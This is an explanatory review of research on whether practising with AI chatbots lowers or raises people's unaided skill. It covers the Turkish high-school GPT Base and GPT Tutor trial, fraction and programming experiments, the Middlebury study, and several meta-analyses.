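Multiplying the first equation by 8 gives 8a + 8c = 1,840. Subtracting this from the second gives 6a = 780, so the theatre sold 130 adult tickets and 100 child tickets. Two students, Chloe and Dan, each use a tool for part of this work.

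| Part of the task | Chloe | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what *a* and *c* stand for | Chloe | Chatbot |
| Write the two equations | Chloe | Chatbot |
| See how to eliminate *c* | Chloe | Chatbot |
| Work out 8 × 230, 2,620 − 1,840 and 780 ÷ 6 | Calculator | Dan |

Chloe and Dan both hand in the right answer. Dan may have spent longer working by hand, but he has practised arithmetic, while Chloe has practised what the lesson was meant to teach. If the next problem is about mixing two kinds of coffee, Chloe has a method to try, whereas Dan needs someone to give him the equations first.

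If this had been an arithmetic lesson for nine-year-olds, Dan would have had the useful practice and Chloe would have skipped it. So whether offloading does harm depends on what the person is trying to learn and what they can already do.

It is sometimes hard to tell which parts of a task build skill. Looking up sources for an essay by hand may seem like clerical work, but it may also teach someone to recognise a bad source. Doing sums by hand may give students a feel for which answers are too large to be right. If a teacher treats such work as incidental and lets a tool do it, students may lose a skill that nobody had thought to test. Finding out which work builds skill requires testing people without the tool on each part of what they are expected to do.

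Most of the laboratory evidence concerns memory, but some concerns problem solving. Grinschgl and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had interacted more with a technical tool were later less successful at solving problems in a transfer test. We would expect this result if using the tool had replaced some of the thinking the practice was meant to develop. It also fits the research on desirable difficulties.

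Jason Lodge, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, expects offloading to AI to widen the gap between students. In EducationHQ's *‘Surface-level mastery’*, he said that students who already know a subject well and can judge their own understanding will be able to use AI to learn faster, while those who don't have these advantages are more likely to bypass the learning they need. The research on confidence makes his prediction plausible, because beginners who doubt their ability have more reason to hand over the hard part, which is often what they most need to practise.

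### What chatbots change

Earlier tools could each do only a narrow kind of work, so students still had to practise some skills themselves. A calculator could not read the theatre problem and decide what the unknowns were, so even a lazy student had to do that part. A search engine could find an essay on the causes of a war but could not write a new one to fit the teacher's question.

A chatbot removes many of these limits. It can choose the method, carry it out and explain the result in algebra, history or programming, and it can adapt its answer when the student asks for something different. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes this change as a move from offloading storage and calculation to offloading the composition of thought. The paper treats the claim that this makes chatbots more harmful than calculators as a hypothesis with early and limited support. The mostly reassuring history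 of calculators is a reason to doubt that hypothesis, although calculators could never do the whole assignment.

The student now has to decide how much to hand over, often many times in one sitting. A chatbot can give a hint, which leaves the student to solve the problem, or a complete solution, which leaves nothing to solve (answer offloading). The pressures that lead people to set too many reminders apply here too. A complete solution saves effort immediately, while the effect of the lost practice may not show until an exam weeks later. Chatbots' default behaviour can also encourage offloading. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports that, during preparation for its experiment, the language model tended to give complete answers unasked.

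Trust in the tool may matter as much as self-doubt. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 times they had used generative AI at work. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task. Because they were describing their own thinking, the study can't show how well they would have done alone. They may also sometimes have been right to trust the AI with a routine job.

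Handing over reasoning, unlike using a shopping list, also means someone has to check the reasoning, because chatbots can be wrong while sounding certain. Checking an argument often takes much the same skill as making one. People are not especially watchful even with simpler aids. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* reports experiments in which researchers secretly added items to information that participants had stored outside their own memory. Participants rarely noticed, and many later remembered the added items as their own. Dan would have a harder error to catch if the chatbot wrote one of the theatre equations incorrectly. He could do the arithmetic perfectly and still get the wrong answer, and he would not have practised writing the equations, which is the skill he would need to find the mistake.

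## Trials in which practice with AI lowered unaided performance

Research on memory and offloading suggests that people learn less when they let a chatbot do the hard part of a task. Since 2023, researchers have run trials in which people practise with a chatbot and are then tested without it. In several of these trials, people who had practised with AI did worse than those who had practised without it. Other trials found the opposite, so these results show that practising with AI can lower unaided performance, but they don't show how often it does.

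### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

The best-known trial ran in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups of mathematics students, nearly 1,000 in total. Two groups were given different chatbots and the third had none. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the set-up in detail.

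About fifty classes in grades nine to eleven had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and the practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

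The school had already placed students in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of the three groups. Control classes practised with their textbook and notes. The others received laptops with one of two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4 language model.

GPT Base was an unrestricted assistant that usually gave students the full answer when they asked for it. Its hidden instructions included the practice problem and directions to tutor the student and carefully follow the student's requests.

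GPT Tutor was designed to give hints and feedback while the student did the solving. Its instructions included the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student had made no progress, GPT Tutor was instructed to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If they gave the slope as 2, it was to warn them that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope directly. It could tell students whether their answer was right but was never to give the full solution.

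The table shows scores out of 100. For each chatbot, it adds the researchers' adjusted difference to the control group's average.

| Group | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

In relative terms, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% below the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the control group. Laptops alone can't explain the GPT Base group's lower exam score, because the GPT Tutor group had them too.

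The 17% fall is 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.19 SD, with a margin of error from about 1 to 10 points. The researchers also preregistered a simpler comparison that did not adjust for earlier grades or for the teacher, and it gave a gap of 3.5 points, or 11% of the control group's score. GPT Base users did worse in every version of the analysis, so the evidence for some harm is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

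GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no clear effect on exam scores. The margin of error on the exam runs from about 3 points below the control group to 2 above, so GPT Tutor may have slightly lowered or raised exam scores.

### Asking for the answer

When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of 57 practice problems, it gave the correct answer only 51% of the time. Students might therefore have done badly on the exam because they learned wrong methods from the chatbot. They might instead have copied its answers and learned little, whether or not the answers were correct.

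Bastani and colleagues used the matched problems to distinguish between these explanations. If wrong methods had misled students, exam scores should have been lowest on problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong. GPT Base's reasoning errors lowered practice scores considerably but had no detectable effect on scores for the matching exam problems. Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much, although students should have found them easier to catch. Both findings suggest that students were copying.

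In this analysis, the estimated exam gap was 3.5 points for problems that GPT Base always got right, about two-thirds of the overall gap. Chatbot errors could not explain a gap on those problems, but copying could. The result is inconclusive because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

The chat logs provide more direct evidence that students relied on the chatbot for answers. In the last session, 36% of students' opening messages to GPT Base asked for the answer and another 26% just repeated the question. Early in the semester, GPT Tutor users most often opened by pasting in the question, but by the fourth session they most often opened by proposing their own answer. They also spent 13% more time with their chatbot than GPT Base users did.

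It is still unclear which part of GPT Tutor's design prevented the harm. GPT Tutor withheld full solutions from students, but it also had the correct solution and the teachers' advice, which GPT Base lacked. A chatbot that gave hints without that information might have done worse.

Students did not notice the harm. In surveys after each exam, GPT Base users rated their learning and exam performance about as highly as control students did. GPT Tutor users rated their own exam performance higher than control students rated theirs, although their scores were no higher. GPT Base users said they would give up about two more minutes of exam time for a chatbot's help than control students would, and GPT Tutor users nearly four more. Like the students in the memory experiments who overrated rereading, they had little reason to change how they studied.

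### Giving up on problems

A person can also do badly without AI because they stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three online experiments on this, which recruited 1,222 people in the United States.

In the first experiment, one group worked on 12 fraction problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the chatbot each problem's solution in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. They then removed the chatbot without warning, and the group had three more problems to solve alone. The control group did all 15 without AI. Everyone saw the correct solution after a wrong answer, and anyone could skip a problem. Because neither wrong answers nor skipped problems affected pay, the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

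The table shows results on the last three problems of each experiment, which nobody had AI for.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably an overestimate, because the chatbot could help weak participants reach the minimum practice score required for inclusion. That requirement and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

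The second experiment corrected this by excluding people based on an unaided test taken before practice, which removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. It also gave control participants a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, so both groups lost something from their screens before the final test. The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points, or 0.20 SD, but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The better of the two fraction experiments therefore supports the claim that AI lowered performance, but gives only weak evidence that it lowered persistence.

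The chatbot in these experiments had the correct solutions, so its mistakes can't explain why people did worse without it. This is further evidence that something besides GPT Base's errors harmed the Turkish students.

The reading experiment used passages and questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American university admissions test. After one unaided question, participants answered five with or without GPT-5 and then three more alone. The AI group answered fewer of the last three correctly and skipped more. The researchers counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage that quickly.

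In the second fraction experiment, the researchers also asked AI users how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and skipped 5%.

Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so these figures do not show that asking for hints protects skill. The 37 people who said they had not used the chatbot had practised alone, as the control group had, yet they solved 89% of the test problems while the control group solved 77%. Some of that difference may be chance, but these people may also have been better at fractions or more motivated from the start. The unaided test before practice found no significant difference between the groups, but it had only three easy problems. Similar hidden differences could explain why hint-seekers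 did better than answer-seekers.

### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning something new, whereas people in the fraction experiments practised something they had learned at school. The programmers all used the programming language Python regularly, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once.

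Each programmer had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. Half could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The researchers told everyone that a quiz would follow but asked them to work as fast as possible. The quiz tested whether people understood Trio's concepts and could read and find errors in code that used it. It did not ask them to write any code.

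The AI group scored 0.74 SD lower. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, but their figures do not quite agree. They report a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is 15 percentage points. A summary of the study by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50% and 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points, although its chart puts the higher score at about 65%. The 17% is therefore in percentage points, whereas the 17% in the Turkish trial is a relative fall. In relative terms, the programmers who used AI scored about a quarter lower.

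People with AI took about 23 minutes on average, and people without it took about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people with AI spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it. Everyone with AI finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second. Even so, the group without AI learned more on average.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

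| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
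| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who kept asking the AI to fix or check their code scored worst and took the longest, so spending more time on the task did not ensure learning. Those who asked only about concepts ran into many errors but resolved them alone, and scored about as well as the control group. The 86% comes from just two people, who would probably have scored well anyway. As in the fraction experiment, people chose how to use the AI, so the table cannot show which habits cause learning.

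Keeping the control group away from AI was difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then recruited from another platform and checked the screen recordings. The fraction and reading experiments asked people not to use outside help, but some may have used it anyway. Secret use could have made the measured gap too small or too large, depending on which group did it more.

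### Tests weeks and years later

All the trials described so far tested people minutes after practice, but Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* tested them after 45 days. Barcaui gave 120 business students at a Brazilian university two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence, and randomly assigned them to work either with ChatGPT or without any chatbot. He later invited them to a session without saying what it was for and gave them a 20-question multiple-choice test.

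The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD. This is evidence of lower retention, but it has several weaknesses:

- Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. The two groups lost similar numbers, but different kinds of student may have dropped out of each.
- Nobody checked whether the students in the group without AI had avoided it. If some of them used it, the measured gap is probably too small.
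- The researcher assigned each student one topic, but the test covered the whole set. Elsewhere the paper describes all the students as having studied the same set. If they had mostly studied one topic, it is hard to see how their method of preparation could have made such a difference to questions on the others.

Barcaui also concludes that ChatGPT users forgot faster, but he did not test either group right after they studied. He assumed in his forgetting curves that both groups started at 100%. The results would look the same if ChatGPT users had learned less and then forgotten at the same rate as the other group.

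The effects in the trials by Barcaui and by Shen and Tamkin were around 0.7 SD, much larger than the roughly 0.2 SD in the Turkish trial and the second fraction experiment. Part of the reason may be that their participants were learning unfamiliar material, so they lost more by missing practice. But the two trials tested only 85 and 52 people, respectively. Small trials usually reach statistical significance only when the measured difference is large, so their significant results tend to overestimate the true effect.

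A much larger study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looks for the effect outside experiments, using data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. Four of its five authors work for McGraw Hill, the platform's publisher. The data do not show which students used AI, so the researchers compared word problems, which students could copy into a chatbot within seconds, with graph problems, which required them to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen.

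If students had started using chatbots for homework, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen compared with the time they spent on graph problems:

relative change = (word time after ÷ word time before) ÷ (graph time after ÷ graph time before) − 1

In a hypothetical example, the average time falls from 10 minutes to 7.2 on word problems and from 8 to 7.6 on graph problems. Time on word problems has then fallen by about 24% relative to graph problems (0.72 ÷ 0.95 − 1). Anything that speeds up both kinds of problem equally, such as faster computers or better-prepared students, cancels out. The actual analysis applies this comparison to 3.2 million interactions from 2015 to 2025 and estimates how much the gap between the two kinds of problem changed per quarter after ChatGPT's release.

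Over eleven quarters, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% in college, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school. Grade 5, where children have less independent access to chatbots, showed no detectable change. On a separate ALEKS placement test for college students, a similar fall appeared only when the test was unsupervised. If students had become faster at word problems, they should have been faster under supervision too.

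To see whether students also knew less, the researchers used 6,698 answers to questions that the placement test assigned at random, all from supervised sessions. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a student with a 70% chance of answering correctly, that would be a drop to about 64%. The margin of error is wide, from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. In unsupervised sessions, the odds rose by 85%, probably because students used AI during the test.

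Few things other than AI use would explain why students became faster and more accurate when unsupervised but less accurate when supervised. Still, the study measured learning time and retention in separate sets of data, so it can't show that the students who hurried through their word problems were the ones who later failed them. Something else, such as a change in how schools taught word problems, may also have weakened students' grasp of them in particular. The retention data begin in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when much else about schooling was changing.

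### Skill that people did not gain

Nearly all of these studies show people gaining less skill than they otherwise would have, although they are often cited as evidence that AI makes people lose skills. The programmers had never used Trio, so they had no skill with it to lose. Barcaui's students had no formal training in artificial intelligence. The Turkish students did not take a test on each topic before practising, so GPT Base users may well have improved during the sessions, but by less than the control group.

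The ALEKS study compares students who took the placement test in different years, so later students could do worse on word problems than earlier ones even if no individual student had become worse at them.

The fraction experiments come closest to showing lost skill, because the participants could already do fractions. In the second experiment, the share of problems that answer-seekers solved fell by 11 percentage points from the first test to the final problems, while the control group's score barely changed. But the answer-seekers are unlikely to have forgotten school arithmetic during a 15-minute session. They more likely missed a chance to refresh the skill, or made less effort once the chatbot was gone.

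### Lost practice and lost persistence

The simpler explanation for the lower scores is that people who let AI do the work miss the thinking that would have built or refreshed the skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* adds that AI may make people less willing to keep trying, and suggests two possible reasons. People used to getting answers in seconds may come to expect that speed, so working alone feels harder than before. They may also get fewer chances to find out what they can do alone, and so give up on problems they could have solved.

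Its own results show that skipping can explain only part of the gap. In the first fraction experiment, the AI group solved 17 fewer problems per 100 than the control group and skipped 9 more. Even if it would have solved all the extra problems it skipped, 8 of the 17 would remain unexplained. The same calculation leaves about half the gap unexplained in the other two experiments.

The AI groups also did worse on the problems they attempted. In the first fraction experiment, they got 71% of these right, compared with 83% for the control group. The figures were 79% and 83% in the second fraction experiment, and 83% and 90% in the reading experiment. This fits with lost practice, but it could also reflect lost patience, because people can enter a careless answer instead of skipping a problem.

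In the Turkish trial, GPT Base users reported spending about as long on the exam as control students, so there is no sign that they gave up early. The exam counted towards their grades, whereas participants in the online experiments lost nothing by skipping. AI may reduce persistence mainly when people have little reason to keep going, though nobody has compared the two directly.

The results of the programming trial fit the lost-practice explanation better. The largest gap between the groups was on questions about finding errors, and the control group had encountered more errors during the tasks and had to fix them without AI. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their overall result.

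Barcaui's results could reflect either lost practice or impatience. Impatience caused by two weeks with ChatGPT seems unlikely to last another six weeks, which favours lost practice. The ChatGPT users also reported studying for an average of 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the other students. Adjusting for study time reduced the gap between the groups from 11 percentage points to 6.5, so shorter study may explain about two-fifths of it. But the ChatGPT users may have studied less because they finished the work sooner or because they were less willing to keep going.

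The ALEKS study found a decline specific to word problems, the kind students could most easily hand to a chatbot. This decline would be expected if students had lost practice with those problems. The study can't test for a general loss of persistence, because students who gave up more easily on everything would do worse on both kinds of problem, and the effect would cancel out when the two are compared.

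The evidence for lost practice is stronger than the evidence for lower persistence, which comes mainly from the first fraction experiment, with its flawed exclusion rule, and the much smaller reading experiment. A clearer test would let people use AI on one task and then give them an unrelated one without it. Fraction practice should make little difference to reading comprehension, so if people who had used a chatbot for fractions then gave up sooner on reading questions, lost practice could not explain it.

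## Trials in which AI access raised unaided performance, and why results differ

Using an ordinary chatbot can also improve people's unaided performance. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States studied an unfamiliar topic with or without AI. Those who could use ChatGPT while studying scored higher on a test taken without it, and they were probably still ahead a week later.

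### Learning a new topic in 35 minutes

The experimenters assigned each student a topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and supplied a short introductory text. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. All could search the web. About half could also use AI, and had ChatGPT open in a browser tab. Nobody had customised the chatbot or told students how to use it. Good scores earned tickets in a cash lottery.

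Students then took a five-question multiple-choice test without notes, internet or AI. About a week later, 205 of them came back for ten more questions and another essay, again without help. They had not known more tests were coming, and none reported studying for them.

| | Average without AI | Effect of AI access | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, same day | 56.3% | +7.2 points | 0.28 |
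| Test, a week later | 50.0% | +3.9 points | 0.21 |
| Essay written while AI was allowed | 5.5 out of 10 | +0.45 | 0.34 |
| Essay written alone a week later | 4.5 out of 10 | +0.33 | 0.24 |

Students had answered about 30% of the questions correctly before they started, so both groups learned a good deal. The same-day gain is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021). The later gain is less certain (p = 0.068). If AI access had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time, and the margin of error runs from just below zero to about 8 percentage points.

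Only the later essay measures learning, because the better grades on the first one partly reflect ChatGPT's writing. A detection program classified 7% of the control group's first essays as AI-written, and the share was 22 percentage points higher in the AI group. A week later, the program detected almost no AI text in either group. The former AI users' essays were still somewhat better, especially in their use of evidence and examples, though the difference in overall quality could be due to chance (p = 0.083).

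These figures compare everyone who was allowed to use AI with everyone who was not, and about 30% of those allowed to use it never opened ChatGPT. For students who used it because they were allowed to, Contractor and Reyes estimate gains of 0.41 SD on the same day and 0.30 SD a week later.

It is unclear whether the gain faded. In a March 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes reported gains of 0.25 SD on the same day and 0.27 SD a week later, from the same experiment. The estimates are so imprecise that analytic choices can affect whether the gain appears to shrink.

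Some students also cheated on the same-day test, and the AI group did so more. Supervisors caught 3% of the control group, and the rate was 5.6 percentage points higher among students who had been allowed AI. When the researchers later asked students directly, the gap was 9.6 points. Contractor and Reyes estimate how much of the gain this could explain:

part of the gain due to cheating = extra share of rule-breakers × how much higher rule-breakers scored

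Rule-breakers caught by supervisors scored 22.1 points higher than other students, so cheating would account for 0.056 × 22.1, or 1.2 points, of the 7.2-point gain. Students who admitted breaking the rules scored 16.4 points higher, which raises the estimate to 1.6 points. Both estimates are about a fifth of the gain. Cheating could account for more, because excluding everyone who admitted it reduced the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD, although the exclusion also made the two groups less comparable. On the test a week later, no students reported cheating and supervisors saw none, so that test is better evidence, even though its result is less certain.

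### Having AI explain and having it write

A research assistant read the ChatGPT logs and sorted students by whether the chatbot had worked with them, for example by explaining concepts, or had done the work for them. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations (SD), between each group and all the students who had no AI.

| What ChatGPT did | Students | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay with AI | Essay alone, a week later |
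|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained or gave feedback | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Did the work | 7 | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

Students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in by far the best essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. Those who had it explain things gained almost nothing on the essay but did better on both tests. This is what we would expect if students learn from explanations but not from finished text. But only seven students left all the work to ChatGPT, and the margin of error on their later test score runs from about 1 standard deviation below the control group to 0.5 above. Students also chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed from the start.

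Both groups worked for nearly all of the 35 minutes, but students with AI spent a smaller share of that time writing and a larger share reading and searching. It is a little surprising that they then did better unaided, because people usually remember more of what they produce themselves. One possible reason is that students without AI spent much of their time on wording and structure, which taught them little about gene editing.

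Students who had not used AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points. The measured effect was 3.9 points, close to the 3.0 guessed by students who had been allowed to use it.

### Evidence from work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a firm that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during live chats. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average, with larger gains for newer and less skilled agents. According to *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026), the researchers also found that agents who had worked with the assistant kept some of their gains when it was down, and that less experienced agents had begun to communicate more like the firm's best ones.

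An outage resembles a removal test because agents lose the AI without choosing to. But agents were not randomly assigned to practise with or without the AI, and outages may have come at unusual times. The evidence also comes from only one kind of work at one firm.

Autor and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with patent lawyers. Contractor and Reyes report that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Under the trial's preregistered plan (Autor, 2025, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*), up to 350 lawyers would draft and criticise patents in two rounds, three months apart. Raters would grade the work without knowing who had used AI.

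Lawyers in the AI group were also to receive training in using the tool for patents, so the trial tests the assistant and the training together. The training alone might have taught them something about good drafting, but that would not by itself explain why only senior lawyers gained. Perhaps a lawyer needs experience to recognize what is good in an AI's draft and learn from it, although novices seemed to learn the most in the customer-support study.

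*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which adults with less schooling did a follow-up task without AI and kept part of the gain they had made with it. The follow-up task did not test retention or transfer.

Lira and colleagues (2025) reported that people who had practised writing cover letters with AI later wrote better ones without it than people who had practised alone. They also compared AI with feedback from professional editors, a harder standard than practising alone. Cover letters follow a fairly fixed pattern, so a writer may learn much of what they need from a good example, whereas seeing one equation solved usually helps less with the next.

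Karny and colleagues (2024), however, reported a null result, and AI access alone had no significant effect in a trial of feedback on people's own thinking. A small trial can miss a modest gain or loss, so a null result does not show that AI is harmless.

Some studies described as evidence of lasting benefit did not clearly test people working without AI. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes an experiment with law students. The researchers suggest that AI gives people a stronger foundation that carries over into later work. But in the final phase, all the students used AI to revise a memo, so that phase measured assisted performance. Students with weak drafts often improved them, while some with strong drafts made theirs worse.

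### What the pooled estimates pool

Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier randomised trials with students and found that AI access raised unaided test scores by an average of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). To be included, a trial had to test students without AI, compare them with students who had no AI access, and have at least 50 participants. Of the pooled estimates discussed here, this one is the closest to a measure of independent skill. The table gives each trial's effect on unaided test scores.

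| What students learned | Students | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Construction engineering | 95 | 0.86 with a structured way of prompting, 0.09 without |
| Dental operations, China | 187 | 0.67 |
| Radiation biology, Cyprus | 70 | 0.52 |
| Orthopaedics, China | 110 | 0.40 |
| Python programming, Germany | 176 | 0.25 and 0.42 in two experiments |
| Economics, Germany | 334 | 0.34 with AI throughout, 0.13 with AI after ten minutes |
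| Mathematics, Sierra Leone | 1,423 | 0.26 |
| English, Nigeria | 759 | 0.24 and 0.21 on two tests |
| Physics, China | 349 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| Python programming, ages 10 to 17 | 69 | −0.05 at once, 0.41 a week later |
| Java programming, Germany | 275 | −0.01 with ChatGPT, −0.07 with a tutor |
| Esperanto, Britain | 572 | 0.04 with ChatGPT, −0.12 with added written guidance |
| Children's heart medicine, China | 77 | −0.07 |
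| Mathematics, Turkey | 839 | −0.19 with an unrestricted chatbot, −0.01 with a tutor |

The average gain of 0.19 SD covers very different uses of AI. In Sierra Leone, teachers used a version of Google's Gemini designed for guided learning in half of their weekly lessons. In China, physics students received AI hints or other feedback on their homework. A student who uses ChatGPT at home has neither a teacher nor a program designed to make them think, so the average poorly predicts that student's gain.

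The choice of trials also favours a positive result. The pool includes only students, so it leaves out the fraction and reading experiments and the trial with experienced programmers, all of which found that AI lowered unaided scores. Barcaui's trial with business students, which also found a loss, is not among the 14 either, although it appears to meet the criteria. Adding these trials would lower the average.

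In research on programming, results depend heavily on whether students take the final test alone. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) pooled ten studies with 1,069 programming students. They estimated an overall effect on exam scores of 0.14 SD, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.47, so they could not tell whether AI had helped or harmed learning.

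Three of those ten studies let the AI group use AI in the exam, and their average effect was 0.76 SD. In the studies that barred it, the average effect was −0.06 SD, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24. The second figure is the relevant one for independent skill, and it is compatible with a moderate gain or loss. Only four of the ten studies were true experiments, so in the others the groups may have differed before the study began.

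The most favourable estimate comes from mathematics. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) is a "living" meta-analysis, updated every two months with new studies. The November 2026 version covers 37 studies and 6,061 participants and reports a gain of 0.52 SD (95% interval 0.32 to 0.72).

This estimate covers more than unaided performance. To be included, studies had to measure mathematics performance, but they could allow AI during the test. They also did not have to assign students at random, and 17 of the 37 did not. The 12 that randomised individual students averaged 0.35 SD, though there are too few data to show whether the design made a difference. In some studies, students did not use AI at all. Teachers or researchers used it to prepare lessons or materials, so the students had better lessons and no chatbot to rely on.

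Strohmaier and colleagues found much larger effects when AI supplemented a teacher (0.68 SD) than when students used it without one (0.21 SD) or when it replaced the teacher (0.09 SD). The pooled effect of 0.52 SD therefore mostly reflects AI use in taught classes. Pooling can also hide harm within a single trial. The Turkish mathematics trial has an average effect of 0.03 SD across its two chatbots in this analysis, although students who used the unrestricted one did worse on the exam.

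### Do unpublished results explain the gains?

Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds a benefit than one that finds no effect, and this publication bias could make AI look more helpful than it is. It could explain part of why many small studies report large gains while the Turkish trial found harm, though it could not have produced the harm itself.

The 14-trial pool gives some reason to suspect publication bias. All of its effects of 0.4 SD or more come from trials with fewer than 200 students, while the four trials with more than 500 students found effects between −0.19 and 0.26 SD. If small trials with disappointing results go unpublished, the published ones will show large gains. The small trials also covered different subjects from the large ones, so the pattern may have another cause. The 0.19 SD average does not correct for publication bias.

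Maier and colleagues found no sign of publication bias among the programming studies, but with only 11 estimates their tests could easily miss it. The mathematics evidence is also mildly reassuring. When Strohmaier and colleagues adjusted for possible publication bias, their estimate hardly changed, from 0.52 to 0.50 SD, although its interval widened to between 0.00 and 0.72.

In other meta-analyses, correcting for publication bias makes a large difference. Wang and Fan (2025) reported substantial benefits from ChatGPT in a widely cited meta-analysis. Six days after it appeared, Bartoš and colleagues published a reanalysis of the same data that found substantial publication bias. Their corrected effect was 0.37 SD, but their paper's title says there is no evidence of an effect on learning performance, presumably because the corrected figure is so uncertain. The journal's editors retracted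 Wang and Fan's paper in April 2026 over discrepancies in the analysis. Boolzen and colleagues (2026) pooled studies across STEM subjects, and their corrected estimate was only 0.08 SD.

Publication bias probably inflates the average benefit in much of this literature. But it can't explain why results differ within one trial, where the same researchers published both a gain and a null result.

### Delay and subject matter

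If AI made practice feel easy but produced little lasting learning, AI users should do relatively well at first and fall behind later. Few trials can test this. It is unclear whether the Middlebury students' advantage shrank over a week. Barcaui found a deficit after 45 days, but he gave no immediate test, so the deficit may have been there from the start.

In the trial with programmers aged 10 to 17, by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023), learners with an AI code generator did 1.67 SD better during training but no better on an unaided test straight afterwards. A week later they were 0.41 SD ahead at modifying code, a result on the edge of statistical significance. In the mathematics meta-analysis, the average for delayed tests was also slightly higher than for immediate ones, but the delayed average comes from three results. The delay before testing may matter a great deal over months or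 years, but it doesn't explain why the trials so far disagree.

Another possible explanation is that AI helps people learn facts but harms their learning of procedures. Reading a chatbot's one-sentence statement of a fact about carbon capture gives a student much of what they need for a multiple-choice question, but students don't learn to solve equations just by reading the answers. The Middlebury gain and the losses in mathematics and fractions fit this explanation.

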